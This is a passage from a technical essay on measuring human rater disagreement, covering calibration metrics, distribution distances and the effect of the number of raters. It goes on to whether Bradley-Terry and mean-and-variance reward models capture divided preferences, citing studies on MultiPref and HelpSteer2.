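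| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Items with labels in the raters' order | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of entropy error | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Average total variation distance | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

Temperature scaling removed most of the ECE but little of the distance from the raters' split. RoBERTa made very large errors on fewer items, but it also matched fewer items almost perfectly. Its average entropy went from 0.26 too low to 0.12 too high. Temperature scaling applies the same constant to every item, so it can't add doubt only where people disagree.

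To see what a good result would look like, Baan and colleagues built two imitation classifiers that used only 20 of the 100 votes on each item. The two had almost identical error distributions, while RoBERTa's errors reached much higher values both before and after scaling. The 20 votes were among the 100 used for scoring, which makes the imitations look slightly more accurate, though the effect is hardly large enough to explain the gap.

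### Later uses and objections

Researchers have since made item-level comparisons on other data. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) uses total variation and another distance to compare people's judgments when the first part of an entailment item is a sentence with their judgments when it is an image. It applies the same distances to models and still reports accuracy against the majority. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compares models with human votes on individual images. Its models agreed unanimously on 93% of the images where people agreed, but also on 78% of those where people disagreed, so agreement among models is a weak indicator of whether an image is ambiguous.

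Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, accept the diagnosis but would keep ECE. They replace the majority label with one drawn at random in proportion to the raters' votes, repeat the draw 100 times and average the results. In the 60/40 example, classifier A would then have an ECE of about 0 and classifier B an ECE of 0.4. They argue that this measures the overconfidence a user encounters when one person's judgment decides whether the model was right.

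They also built an artificial dataset to show how the majority label misleads. It has three clusters of points, and the simulated raters agree on two and split 70/30 on the middle one. Temperature scaling against the majority label reduced the ordinary ECE from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised the ECE against randomly drawn labels from 6.3% to 9.6%. The fitted temperature of 0.62 made the network more certain. On CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs with about 50 human votes each, the best temperature for one network was 2.03 against the majority label and 3.18 against the raters' vote shares.

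Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, gets a similar result without random draws. For two-label tasks, SMECE replaces the share of correct predictions in each ECE bin with the average soft label. It is zero for a classifier that outputs every item's soft label. Leznik also claims that ECE favors an overconfident model even when the labels are individual yes-or-no outcomes. That seems wrong for large samples, because ECE averages the outcomes in a bin before comparing them with the probabilities, and he concedes elsewhere that a perfect model's error then tends to zero. His argument holds when the labels are majority votes.

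Both revisions still have a weakness of binning, because averaging over comments can hide the error on each one. Suppose 90% of raters call half the comments toxic and 30% call the other half toxic, and a classifier gives every comment a probability of 0.6. The average share of toxic votes is also 0.6, so the revised ECE and SMECE are both about zero, even though the classifier is off by 0.3 on every comment and cannot tell the two halves apart. Item-level distances are better for checking whether a boundary stays graded, provided there are enough votes per item to use them.

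Baan and colleagues acknowledge that the item-level measures are also limited, because a split describes the population that voted and another population may split differently.

### Other distances between two sets of shares

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) lists several other ways to express the gap between a model and its raters as one number, including cross-entropy, Jensen-Shannon divergence and the correlation between the model's entropy and the raters'. Below, p stands for the raters' shares and q for the model's probabilities.

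- Total variation, ½ Σ |p_c − q_c|, is 0.3 if the raters split 60/40 and the model gives 0.9 and 0.1. It misses any order among the labels. If every rater gives a response 4 out of 5, it is equally bad for a model to predict 5 or 1.
- Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m is the average of p and q and KL(p‖m) = Σ p_c ln(p_c/m_c). It gives more weight to changes near zero. The distance between 100/0 and 90/10 is 0.19, while that between 60/40 and 50/50 is only 0.07. It also ignores order, and we cannot read it as a share of raters.
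- Wasserstein distance suits ordered labels. It is the smallest amount of probability, times the number of steps, that one would have to move to turn one set of shares into the other. For a scale of K points it is Σ |P_k − Q_k|, where P_k and Q_k are the shares at or below point k and k runs from 1 to K − 1. In the example of the fours, predicting 5 costs 1 and predicting 1 costs 3. It misses the possibility that the steps differ in size, such as when raters see a bigger gap between 1 and 2 than between 4 and 5.
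- Cross-entropy to the soft label is −Σ p_c ln q_c. Its lowest possible value depends on the raters. A perfect model scores 0.67 on a 60/40 item and 0 on a unanimous one, so the raw number misses the difference between a bad model and a divided set of raters.

Subtracting the raters' own entropy from cross-entropy leaves KL(p‖q), which is zero for a perfect match. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, prefer this direction of KL because it grows without limit when a model gives almost no probability to a label that some raters chose. For rater shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reverse direction, KL(q‖p), is 0 at an exact match and 0.51 when the model puts everything on the first label, so they are mistaken in saying that the one-label answer gives the lowest value. The reverse direction encourages a one-label answer only when something prevents the model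 from matching all the shares.

Learning with Disagreements, a competition to predict raters' answers, scored entries with cross-entropy in earlier editions. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the organizers replaced it after Rizzi and colleagues showed in 2024 that it has several counterintuitive properties. They now use Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation, and Wasserstein distance for rating scales. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), by one of the competing teams, explains that the contest also has a task of predicting each rater's labels, which no distance between overall shares can test.

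The choice of distance measure can change which model looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as toxicity judges on Civil Comments. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first by KL(judge‖human), and its decisions to allow or block a comment matched the raters' 61% of the time. Mistral Small ranked first by KL(human‖judge), the direction that Singh and colleagues recommend, but its decisions matched only 6% of the time. These figures assume that nobody who ticked "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If 40% of them would have, Mistral Small matched every decision. A distance can therefore be a sound way to compare shares and still favor a poor model for a particular job. Which models count as poor can also depend on whether raters would have accepted more than one answer, which the form didn't record.

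### Measures for comparisons between responses

Many preference datasets have too few votes per pair for an accurate split, but enough to identify some pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. Zhang and colleagues therefore test whether a reward model can pick out the divided pairs. Each pair gets a suspicion score, which for an ordinary reward model is higher when the margin is smaller. The measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC:

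AUROC = P(s_divided > s_other) + ½ P(s_divided = s_other)

where s_divided is the score of a randomly chosen divided pair and s_other that of a randomly chosen pair from the rest. A value of 1 means that every divided pair scores higher than every other pair, and guessing gives 0.5.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. If a reward model gave the response it preferred a probability of 0.98 on every divided pair and 0.99 on every other pair, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, even though 0.98 is far too high for a pair that splits raters 60/40. AUROC also depends on what is in the comparison group. If that group includes many ties, a reward model that correctly gives them tiny margins will seem to confuse them with divided pairs.

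Pairwise calibration takes the size of the split into account. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, define it for an ensemble, which is a set of reward functions with weights that add up to 1. For each pair of responses, p̂ is the total weight of the reward functions that score the first response higher, and p* is the share of raters who prefer it. The calibration error is the average of

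(p̂ − p*)²

over prompts and pairs of responses. Suppose an ensemble has ten equally weighted reward functions, seven of which prefer A, and 60% of raters prefer A. The squared gap is 0.01. A single reward function can only produce a p̂ of 0 or 1, so the best it can do on this pair is 0.16. The size of its margin makes no difference, which means that the measure misses the gradation in a Bradley-Terry model's probabilities.

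Pairwise calibration also gives little information about choices among three or more responses. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50/50, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half ranked them C, A, B. Yet nobody in the first population ranks B first, while half the raters in the second do. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of raters can produce the same pairwise shares, so they aim for any ensemble that matches the shares and do not claim to recover the groups behind them.

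### What a few raters can tell us

All these measures use the observed split in place of the population's. The two are roughly equal with 100 votes per item, but the preference datasets in the previous section have only three to five. The table shows the consequences for an item on which the population splits 60/40, assuming each rater is drawn independently at random.

| Raters per item | Chance that all agree | Chance that the majority is wrong | Average squared error of the observed share |
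|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 35% | 0.080 |
| 5 | 9% | 32% | 0.048 |
| 11 | 0.4% | 25% | 0.022 |
| 101 | Almost 0 | 2% | 0.002 |

A sample's majority is "wrong" here if it differs from the population's majority. Three raters will often all agree on a disputed item, and they will fail to agree 27% of the time on a settled item that splits 90/10. If half of a dataset's items split 60/40 and the other half 90/10, more than a quarter of the unanimous items will be 60/40 items, and about the same proportion of the 2–1 items will be 90/10 items.

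The last column is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the population's share and n is the number of raters. A model's squared error against the observed share contains this amount on top of its true error:

E[(q − p_obs)²] = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

Halpern and colleagues prove the corresponding result for ensembles. On 60/40 items with three raters, a perfect model would have an average squared error of 0.08, equivalent to being off by 0.28 on every item. This added error is the same for every model, so on average it does not change which model ranks first. But it makes the absolute figures hard to interpret and makes it hard to compare datasets with different numbers of raters.

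With at least two raters per item, one can estimate the extra term as p_obs(1 − p_obs)/(n − 1) and subtract it for each item. For three raters, the correction is 0.11 when they split 2–1 and zero when they agree. On 60/40 items the raters split 72% of the time, so the average correction is the required 0.08.

Having few raters is a worse problem for total variation, because it can change how the models rank. With only one rater per 60/40 item, classifier A is off by 0.4 when the rater sides with the majority and by 0.6 otherwise, which averages 0.48. Classifier B averages 0.4, so it scores better. With three raters, A beats B, but a classifier that gives 0.67 scores best. Baan and colleagues list as an advantage of DistCE that it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by giving the true shares. This holds for DistCE when the shares are known or there are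 very many votes, but with a handful of votes it holds only for squared error.

### More raters or more items?

A developer with money for 1,000 ratings could buy one rating on each of 1,000 items or ten on each of 100. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) studied this trade-off by simulating raters and pairs of models from seven real datasets and checking how reliably a test would detect that one model was better. For a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make the results more reproducible than spreading the ratings over more items. The paper's 2026 version adds that even five to ten ratings per item are not enough for many common measures.

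Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, present a Google Research framework for balancing the number of items against the number of raters per item. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the underlying study concluded that the usual three to five raters are too few and that reliable benchmarks need at least ten. About 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the developer divides them well. An evaluation based on majority votes does better with many items and fewer raters, while one meant to capture the range of opinion needs more raters on each item.

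Other results show that a few ratings per item can help a lot when the goal is modest. Tao and colleagues found that one randomly chosen vote per item was enough to fit a temperature about as well as the full shares did, because they were estimating a single number for the whole dataset and errors on individual items averaged out. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, going from one rating per item to three improved the choice of a judge more than switching to a better agreement measure did. Adding a "maybe" option to the form made one rating as useful as three had been without it. These findings are compatible with the advice to collect ten or more ratings, because measuring how a particular comment divides people is much harder than setting a temperature or choosing among judges.

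*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more raters to items that are likely to divide people and fewer to items with a strong consensus. That would save money if developers could predict which items will divide people. But the same study, which introduces an "Opposition Index" for items whose raters take opposing sides, found that models often underestimate opposition where it is highest. A developer who relied on such predictions would give some of the most divisive items too few raters, so it would be prudent to start with several raters on every item.

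### Ties and splits

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the individual rater, so even with unlimited raters, an even split gives a margin of zero whether the two responses are nearly identical or each has firm supporters. A reward model that gives both kinds of pair a zero margin is perfectly calibrated to the split, but its output doesn't distinguish the near-copies from the pair where either response would dissatisfy half the users.

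Richer answers from the raters would separate the two cases, as in this invented example with ten raters per pair.

| What the ten raters provide | Two equally good responses | Two responses that divide people |
|---|---|---|
| A forced choice | Five choose A, five choose B | Five choose A, five choose B |
| A choice with a tie option and degrees of preference | Ten ties | Five say A is significantly better, five say B is |
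| A score from 1 to 5 for each response | Everyone gives both responses a 4 | Five give A a 5 and B a 2, five do the reverse |
| A second forced choice a month later | About half change their answer | Almost nobody changes |

MultiPref contains the answers in the second row, and HelpSteer2 contains those in the third. Zhang and colleagues used these answers to sort their test pairs into agreed preferences (no rater rejected the majority's choice), agreed ties (most raters saw no difference), and diverging preferences. This lets researchers check a reward model's margins on ties and on divided pairs separately.

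The data have to record which rater gave each score. In the divisive pair above, each response receives five 5s and five 2s. Each would receive the same scores if five generous raters gave both responses a 5 and five strict raters gave both a 2, but then every rater would consider the pair a tie. The spread of scores for each response shows that raters disagree about its quality, but determining whether they disagree about which response is better requires comparing the two scores each rater gave.

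## Do reward models give smaller margins when raters are divided?

In theory, they should. A reward model learns by adjusting its scores to minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly its probabilities fit the raters' answers. If a share p of the raters prefer response A to response B, and the margin is m = r_A − r_B, the Bradley-Terry loss on that pair is

L(m) = −p ln σ(m) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(m))

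where σ is the logistic function. The slope of this curve is σ(m) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) equals p, which happens at

m = ln(p / (1 − p))

The best margin is therefore the one that reproduces the split, such as 0.405 for 60/40 or 2.197 for 90/10. Training on the share as a soft label gives the same result as entering each vote as a separate example, because the losses of ten votes add up to ten times the loss above and have the same minimum.

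A majority label replaces p with 1. The slope is then always negative, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. For a pair that splits 60/40, the two kinds of label compare like this:

| Margin | Loss with the 60/40 split as the target | Loss with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.41 | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 2.20 | 0.984 | 0.105 |
| 5.00 | 2.007 | 0.007 |

A reward model trained on majority labels can still give smaller margins to pairs that divide raters. It scores a new pair by its resemblance to the training pairs, and the majority in a small panel often differs from the majority in the population. Suppose many training pairs look alike to the model, the population splits 60/40 on each of them, and three raters vote on each. The panel majority will favor the more popular response on 65% of these pairs, so the best margin is 0.61. If the population splits 90/10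 instead, that figure rises to 97%, and the best margin is 3.55. Both margins are larger than they should be, but the margin for the divided pairs is still much smaller.

### Margins on agreed and divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues checked this by training separate reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, all starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter chat model that Meta released in 2024. For each dataset, they trained one Bradley-Terry model on majority labels and another on every individual vote. They tested the models on held-out pairs, 500 from MultiPref and 576 from HelpSteer2.

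The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to whichever response it scored higher. The figure cannot go below 0.5.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preferences | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed ties | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging preferences | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
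| Strongly diverging preferences | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |
| All pairs | 0.762 | 0.647 | 0.725 | 0.688 |

The strongly diverging pairs are those with a significant preference on each side. There were only 74 of them in the MultiPref test set and 69 in HelpSteer2, so small differences in that row mean little.

With majority labels on MultiPref, the model was about as confident on diverging pairs as on agreed ones. Its confidence on diverging pairs averaged 0.798, which is more than the votes could justify, because four raters who disagree about which response is better can split at most 3–1, or 0.75.

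Training on every vote lowered the average for diverging pairs to 0.663, which is reasonable. But it also lowered the average for agreed pairs to 0.669, even though no rater had rejected the majority's choice on those pairs. The right figure for agreed pairs is below 1, because four raters can agree by chance on a pair that divides the wider population, but it is surely well above 0.67.

The overall averages make this look better than it is. On MultiPref, the all-votes model's preferred response matched 64.8% of individual judgments, and the model gave that response an average probability of 64.7%. The model trained on majority labels matched 66.3% and averaged 76.2%. The paper does not state how tied votes count towards the match rates, so the closeness of the all-votes model's two figures may be partly luck. Still, the figures suggest that training on every vote corrected the model's average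 confidence without teaching it to predict where people disagree.

On HelpSteer2, both models were less confident on diverging pairs than on agreed ones, by 0.03 to 0.04. For the all-votes model, the average confidences correspond to margins of about 0.74 on diverging pairs and 0.93 on agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the models' preferences on diverging pairs as "akin to" those on agreed pairs. This description fits MultiPref well, but it leaves out the small difference in the right direction on HelpSteer2.

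They also trained regression models on HelpSteer2 to predict each response's 1-to-5 rating. These models should also give smaller gaps when raters are divided, because they are trained to minimise squared error, and the prediction that does this is the average rating. If half the raters give A a 5 and B a 2 and the other half do the reverse, both averages are 3.5 and the gap is zero. After training on all the ratings, the average gap was 0.68 points on agreed preferences, 0.57 on diverging ones and 0.69 on strongly diverging ones. Agreed preferences include some mild ones, which should have small gaps, but the average gap should still be smaller for strongly diverging pairs than for agreed ones. So the problem isn't limited to the Bradley-Terry formula.

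### Small margins as a warning sign

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, small margins identified the pairs that divided raters no better than guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Bradley-Terry models trained on all votes scored 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.489 on HelpSteer2. Those trained on majority labels scored 0.458 and 0.482, and the regression models scored 0.481 and 0.488.

Two larger reward models from other developers also did no better than guessing on MultiPref. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.494, and Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron scored 0.400. Increasing size alone evidently does not solve the problem, although these models were also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

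Most of these scores are indistinguishable from guessing. With about 500 test pairs, chance alone would move an AUROC by roughly 0.03 or 0.04 in either direction. Nemotron's 0.400 is further below 0.5 than chance would explain, possibly because the comparison group seems to include pairs that raters agreed were ties. A model that rightly gives those ties small margins gets a lower score for doing so. Small margins are a poor sign that raters disagree, but they may be a fair sign that raters see little difference between two responses, since ties had the lowest averages in all four columns of the table above.

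### Why training on every vote was not enough

The experiment tests the most obvious explanation, that majority voting deletes the disagreement before training starts. Restoring the votes lowered the model's confidence on all pairs but hardly changed the difference between agreed and divided pairs, so majority voting can't be the whole cause.

The text of two responses must give at least some indication of whether people will disagree about them. Reward models that output a spread of scores, built from the same starting model and datasets as the Bradley-Terry models, picked out divided pairs somewhat better than chance. However, most of them also learned from information that the Bradley-Terry models did not use, such as whether a preference was slight or significant, so it is unclear whether the spread of scores or the extra information helped.

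The remaining explanations are conjecture. Here are three that the experiment leaves open.

- The models may have had too little data. Both datasets are small, with only a few votes on each pair. That may be enough to learn a general taste for longer or better organized answers, but too little to learn when that taste is controversial. The experiment did not vary the amount of data.
- Diverging pairs may simply contain more contrasting responses. A model that has learned to reward length will give a large margin when one response is much longer than the other, and such pairs are also the ones that split raters. This would explain why strong disagreement went with higher confidence than milder disagreement in every column.
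- Ties may distort the margins. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that if raters who see no difference must still choose a winner, the reward model will learn the wrong strength of preference. Raters could mark ties in MultiPref, but the Bradley-Terry formula has no place for them, and a pair with one vote for A and three ties looks unanimous once the ties are gone. I​f this were the main problem, though, one would expect the worst margins on ties, where the models in fact did best.

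A reward model also can't always give every pair its best margin. The formula for that margin treats each pair separately, but the model gives each response a single score, so its margins have to add up. If A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A must score 2 points higher than C. The margins implied by a divided group's votes may not add up this way.

### Bradley-Terry training and the Borda count

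Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count when raters' answers depend on "hidden context". Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or what instructions they had. The Borda count is named after a voting rule. For a response a, it amounts to the average, over the other responses b, of the share of raters who prefer a to b.

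The reasoning is short. Let p(a,b) be the share of raters who prefer a to b. When the loss is at its minimum, every response a satisfies

Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b p(a,b)

so the model's predicted wins for a response match its actual wins in total, though not necessarily against each rival. The left-hand side rises with r_a. A response with a higher score must therefore have a higher total on the right, which is its Borda count multiplied by the number of rivals. (The full proof adds a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single minimum and leaves the ranking intact.)

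In an invented example, a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and ten raters compare three answers. One is long and detailed, one is short, and the third is the short answer with typos. Six raters want detail and four want brevity. The first two rows show how much a rater in each group values each answer.

| | Long answer | Short answer | Short answer with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each of the six who want detail | 10 | 3 | 2 |
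| Value to each of the four who want brevity | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Average value | 7.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Borda count | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Bradley-Terry score | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

The long answer has by far the highest average value, and it beats each of the others by six votes to four. The reward model still ranks the short answer first, giving it a 58% chance of beating the long one. This happens because all ten raters prefer the short answer to the copy of it with typos, which raises the short answer's Borda count, while the long answer beats that copy only 6–4. Without the copy in the data, the model would favor the long answer by a margin of 0.41, which matches the formula for a single pair.

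More votes would not help, because the example already uses the true shares. No three scores can reproduce two 60/40 splits and a unanimous one in this arrangement.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that this can happen even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average value in every pair, as it does here. Under a mild further condition, the model ranks responses by average value if disagreement behaves like random error, meaning that raters' departures from the average are independent from one response to the next and follow the same distribution for each. A taste for brevity isn't independent in this way, since someone who likes the short answer will usually like its copy too.

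A different training method could not fully solve the problem if it still used only comparisons, because comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them. Suppose the six raters who want detail valued the long answer at 4 instead of 10. Every vote would be the same, but the long answer's average would fall to 3.6, below the short answer's 3.8. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from poorer families, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less, which greatly harms the few who need it. They add that giving more weight to strong preferences is also risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences would then have the most influence.

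They checked the theorem on an artificial problem whose items are numbers from 0 to 1. An item below 0.8 is worth its own number to every rater. An item a of 0.8 or more is worth 2a to half the raters and nothing to the other half, so its average value is still a. The Borda count ranks the disputed item 0.9 level with the undisputed item 0.4, and the scores from ordinary preference training followed the Borda count closely.

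The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all possible responses, and a model that can give any response any score. Real training meets none of these conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, notes that the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head, as happened to the long answer. It also reports Dai and Fleisig's objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot's possible responses are countless and related to one another, and the chatbot changes while the data come in. The theorem shows that single scores can misstate a split even under ideal conditions, but whether this explains the MultiPref results is an open question. Most preference datasets have only one pair of responses per prompt, so the conflict would have to arise indirectly, through features such as length that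 recur across prompts.

### Newer tests

The reward models in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 experiments date from 2024, and developers have since built benchmarks that measure margins. *RewardBench 2* (2025) includes a set of prompts, called Ties, with several correct answers each. A reward model gets credit for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and for leaving a bigger gap between correct and incorrect answers than between the best- and worst-scored correct ones. Suppose the prompt is to name a prime number below ten, and the model scores 3, 5 and 7 at 4.0, 3.6 and 3.1, and 9 at 2.9. The order is right, but the correct answers' scores span 0.9, while 9 is only 0.2 below the lowest of them. The aim is for a language model trained on these rewards to gain more from answering correctly than from choosing one correct answer over another.

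Ties is a sensible test of whether margins mean anything, but it covers equally good answers rather than answers that divide raters. A reward model could score perfectly on it and still give as large a margin to a pair that splits raters 60/40 as to one that splits them 95/5. The set is also small. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) counts 1,865 cases in the whole benchmark and 1,763 without Ties, a difference of 102. It excludes those cases because they don't suit its evaluation method.

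*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions with the spread of HelpSteer2 ratings for each response. On helpfulness, 43% of responses had ratings at least two points apart. A baseline that predicted a single value for each response had an average Wasserstein distance of 1.032 from the raters' scores. Giving every response the same overall spread of ratings did about as well, at 1.030. This confirms how much a single value leaves out, but no single value can express a spread, so the result does not show whether margins shrink on pairs that divide raters.

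Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) make the closest recent comparison in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They trained Bradley-Terry models on soft labels and on majority labels from four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using Llama models with one to eight billion parameters. With the three-billion-parameter model, soft labels produced smaller margins than majority labels, as the theory predicts.

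Smaller margins helped on some tests and hurt on others. After training on PersonalLLM, the largest of the four datasets, the soft-label and majority-label models were about equally accurate on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences (59.2% and 59.5%), but their cross-entropy was 0.729 and 1.251. A model that gave every pair a probability of 0.5 would score 0.693, so even the soft-label model was slightly overconfident, and the majority-label model was far more so. After training on MultiPref, however, the majority-label model did better on the original RewardBench, whose pairs mostly have a clearly better answer. Its accuracy was 75.9%, against 71.7% for the soft-label model, and the mean squared error of its probabilities was 0.194, against 0.209. One would expect this kind of result if soft labels shrink the margins on clear cases as well as disputed ones.

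Soft labels therefore still reduce margins overall with newer models and more data. But Fang and colleagues pool all pairs when they compare margins, so the evidence that soft labels reduce margins about as much on agreed pairs as on the divided pairs they are meant to affect still comes from the reward models of 2024.

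## Can a reward model be trained to represent disagreement?

Soft labels make a single-score reward model less confident, but its margins still poorly predict which pairs raters disagree on. Researchers have therefore tried changing what the model outputs. Some models give each response a mean and a spread, some predict the whole distribution of ratings, and some consist of several reward functions that can score the same response differently. These models can represent more than a single score, but they need different data, and the extra output doesn't always measure disagreement among raters.

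### Adjusting the margins of a single score

The smallest change keeps one score per response and penalises large margins. A simple version trains on majority labels and adds a penalty to the loss:

L(m) = −ln σ(m) + (c/2)m²

Here m is the margin in favor of the majority's choice and c sets the strength of the penalty. The loss is lowest where cm = 1 − σ(m). With c = 1, the best margin is 0.40, which is about right for a pair that raters split 60/40. But a unanimous pair has the same majority label, so it gets a margin of 0.40 too. A 90/10 pair would get its correct margin of 2.20 only if the penalty were about 22 times weaker. A developer who knows each split well enough to set the penalty for each pair could use the split as a soft label instead.

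Halpern and colleagues describe several more elaborate versions from 2024. One adds a regularizer to the language model's training to keep the majority's preference from crowding out all others. Another makes smaller updates where raters' answers vary more, and a third weights pairs by how uncertain the rater or the context is. Halpern and colleagues object that a single score can still oversimplify real differences of opinion.

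Soft labels are the most direct way to adjust margins, but their effect varies with model size. Besides the three-billion-parameter model described earlier, Fang and colleagues trained one- and eight-billion-parameter models on MultiPref. Soft labels cut the smallest model's accuracy on RewardBench from 58.6% to 44.7%, worse than guessing, but raised the largest model's from 69.0% to 72.6%. On the human preferences in PPE-P, they lowered cross-entropy from 0.888 to 0.696 for the smallest model and from 0.911 to 0.663 for the largest. Since a model that gives every pair even odds scores 0.693, most of that improvement comes from lower confidence across all pairs.

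### A mean and a spread for each response

A mean-and-variance reward model outputs two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a standard deviation s. Together they describe a bell curve of the values that different raters might place on the response. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who modeled comparisons this way in the 1920s. If a rater's values for A and B are independent draws from their two curves, then

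P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose A's mean is higher than B's by 1. If both deviations are 1, the formula predicts a 76/24 split, and if both are 3, it predicts 59/41. The model can therefore bring a prediction closer to even without moving the means together.

The values of two near-identical responses shouldn't be treated as independent, since a rater who likes one will like the other. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by giving the difference between the two values a variance of s_A² + s_B² − 2ρs_As_B. The correlation ρ is the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant tuned on separate data. If s_A and s_B are both 2, the difference has a standard deviation of 2.83 when ρ is 0 and 0.89 when ρ is 0.9. Zhang and colleagues use ρ only during training, because a new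 pair has no votes to calculate it from.

They also use how strongly raters prefer a response. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 up to 1.5 as a slight preference, and one of 1.5 or more as a significant preference. The table shows what this mapping predicts for two pairs whose responses have equal means.

| Standard deviation of the difference | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
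|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 31% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 31% |

A forced choice would split 50/50 on both pairs, but the graded answers differ. Training minimises the KL divergence between the model's and the raters' shares for the five answers.

To detect divided pairs, Zhang and colleagues calculate |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(s_A + s_B), with λ tuned on 500 other pairs. A low value suggests that a pair is divided, because the means are close together relative to the spreads. The table compares this model with two others and with a plain Bradley-Terry model. AUROC measures how well each model identifies the pairs on which raters had significant preferences in both directions.

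| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, trained only on which response won | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, trained on ties and strength of preference | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Distribution over the five ratings | not applicable | not applicable | 0.659 | 0.648 |

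The full mean-and-variance model loses no accuracy and detects divided pairs better than chance. But even on MultiPref, it gives a divided pair a higher disagreement score than another pair only about 62 times in 100. That could help a developer decide which pairs to send to more raters, but it is too unreliable for labeling individual pairs as divisive. Chance could also move these figures by 0.03 or 0.04, so the MultiPref result is still well above 0.5, but the 0.582 for HelpSteer2 is less certain.

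The second row is the method Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023. It ignores ties and strength of preference, and treats the two responses as independent. Its accuracy on MultiPref is barely above guessing, but predicting a variance doesn't have to reduce accuracy this much. Fang and colleagues trained a similar eight-billion-parameter model on soft labels from MultiPref, and it scored 78.3% on RewardBench, against 72.6% for the Bradley-Terry model with the same labels.

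### Why choices alone cannot fix the spread

In the formula for P(A preferred to B), multiplying every mean and deviation by 10 makes the top and bottom of the fraction ten times larger, so the probability stays the same. A deviation of 1 can therefore describe the same choices as a deviation of 10. Adding a constant to every mean also leaves the probability unchanged. Fang and colleagues conclude that comparisons alone cannot identify the means and deviations, however many are collected.

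Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt without changing any predicted choice. It is therefore impossible to tell from choices alone whether people are more divided over two poems than over two recipes. If the multiplier had to be the same for every prompt, the model could rank responses by how much they divide people. A trained model will still output deviations for the poems and the recipes, but their relative size depends on how the network generalises.

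When a prompt has only two responses, how much each contributes to the disagreement is also ambiguous. The formula depends on the sum of the squared deviations, so deviations of 2 and 2 fit as well as deviations of 1 and 2.65. The model may attribute the disagreement equally to both responses or mostly to one.

Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs remove the first ambiguity. Since a tie means a difference of less than 0.5, multiplying everything by 10 would turn most ties into significant preferences and raise the loss. The cut-offs fix the scale only to the extent that raters agree on what "slightly better" means, and they can't fix it for a dataset that records only the winner.

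### Two anchors

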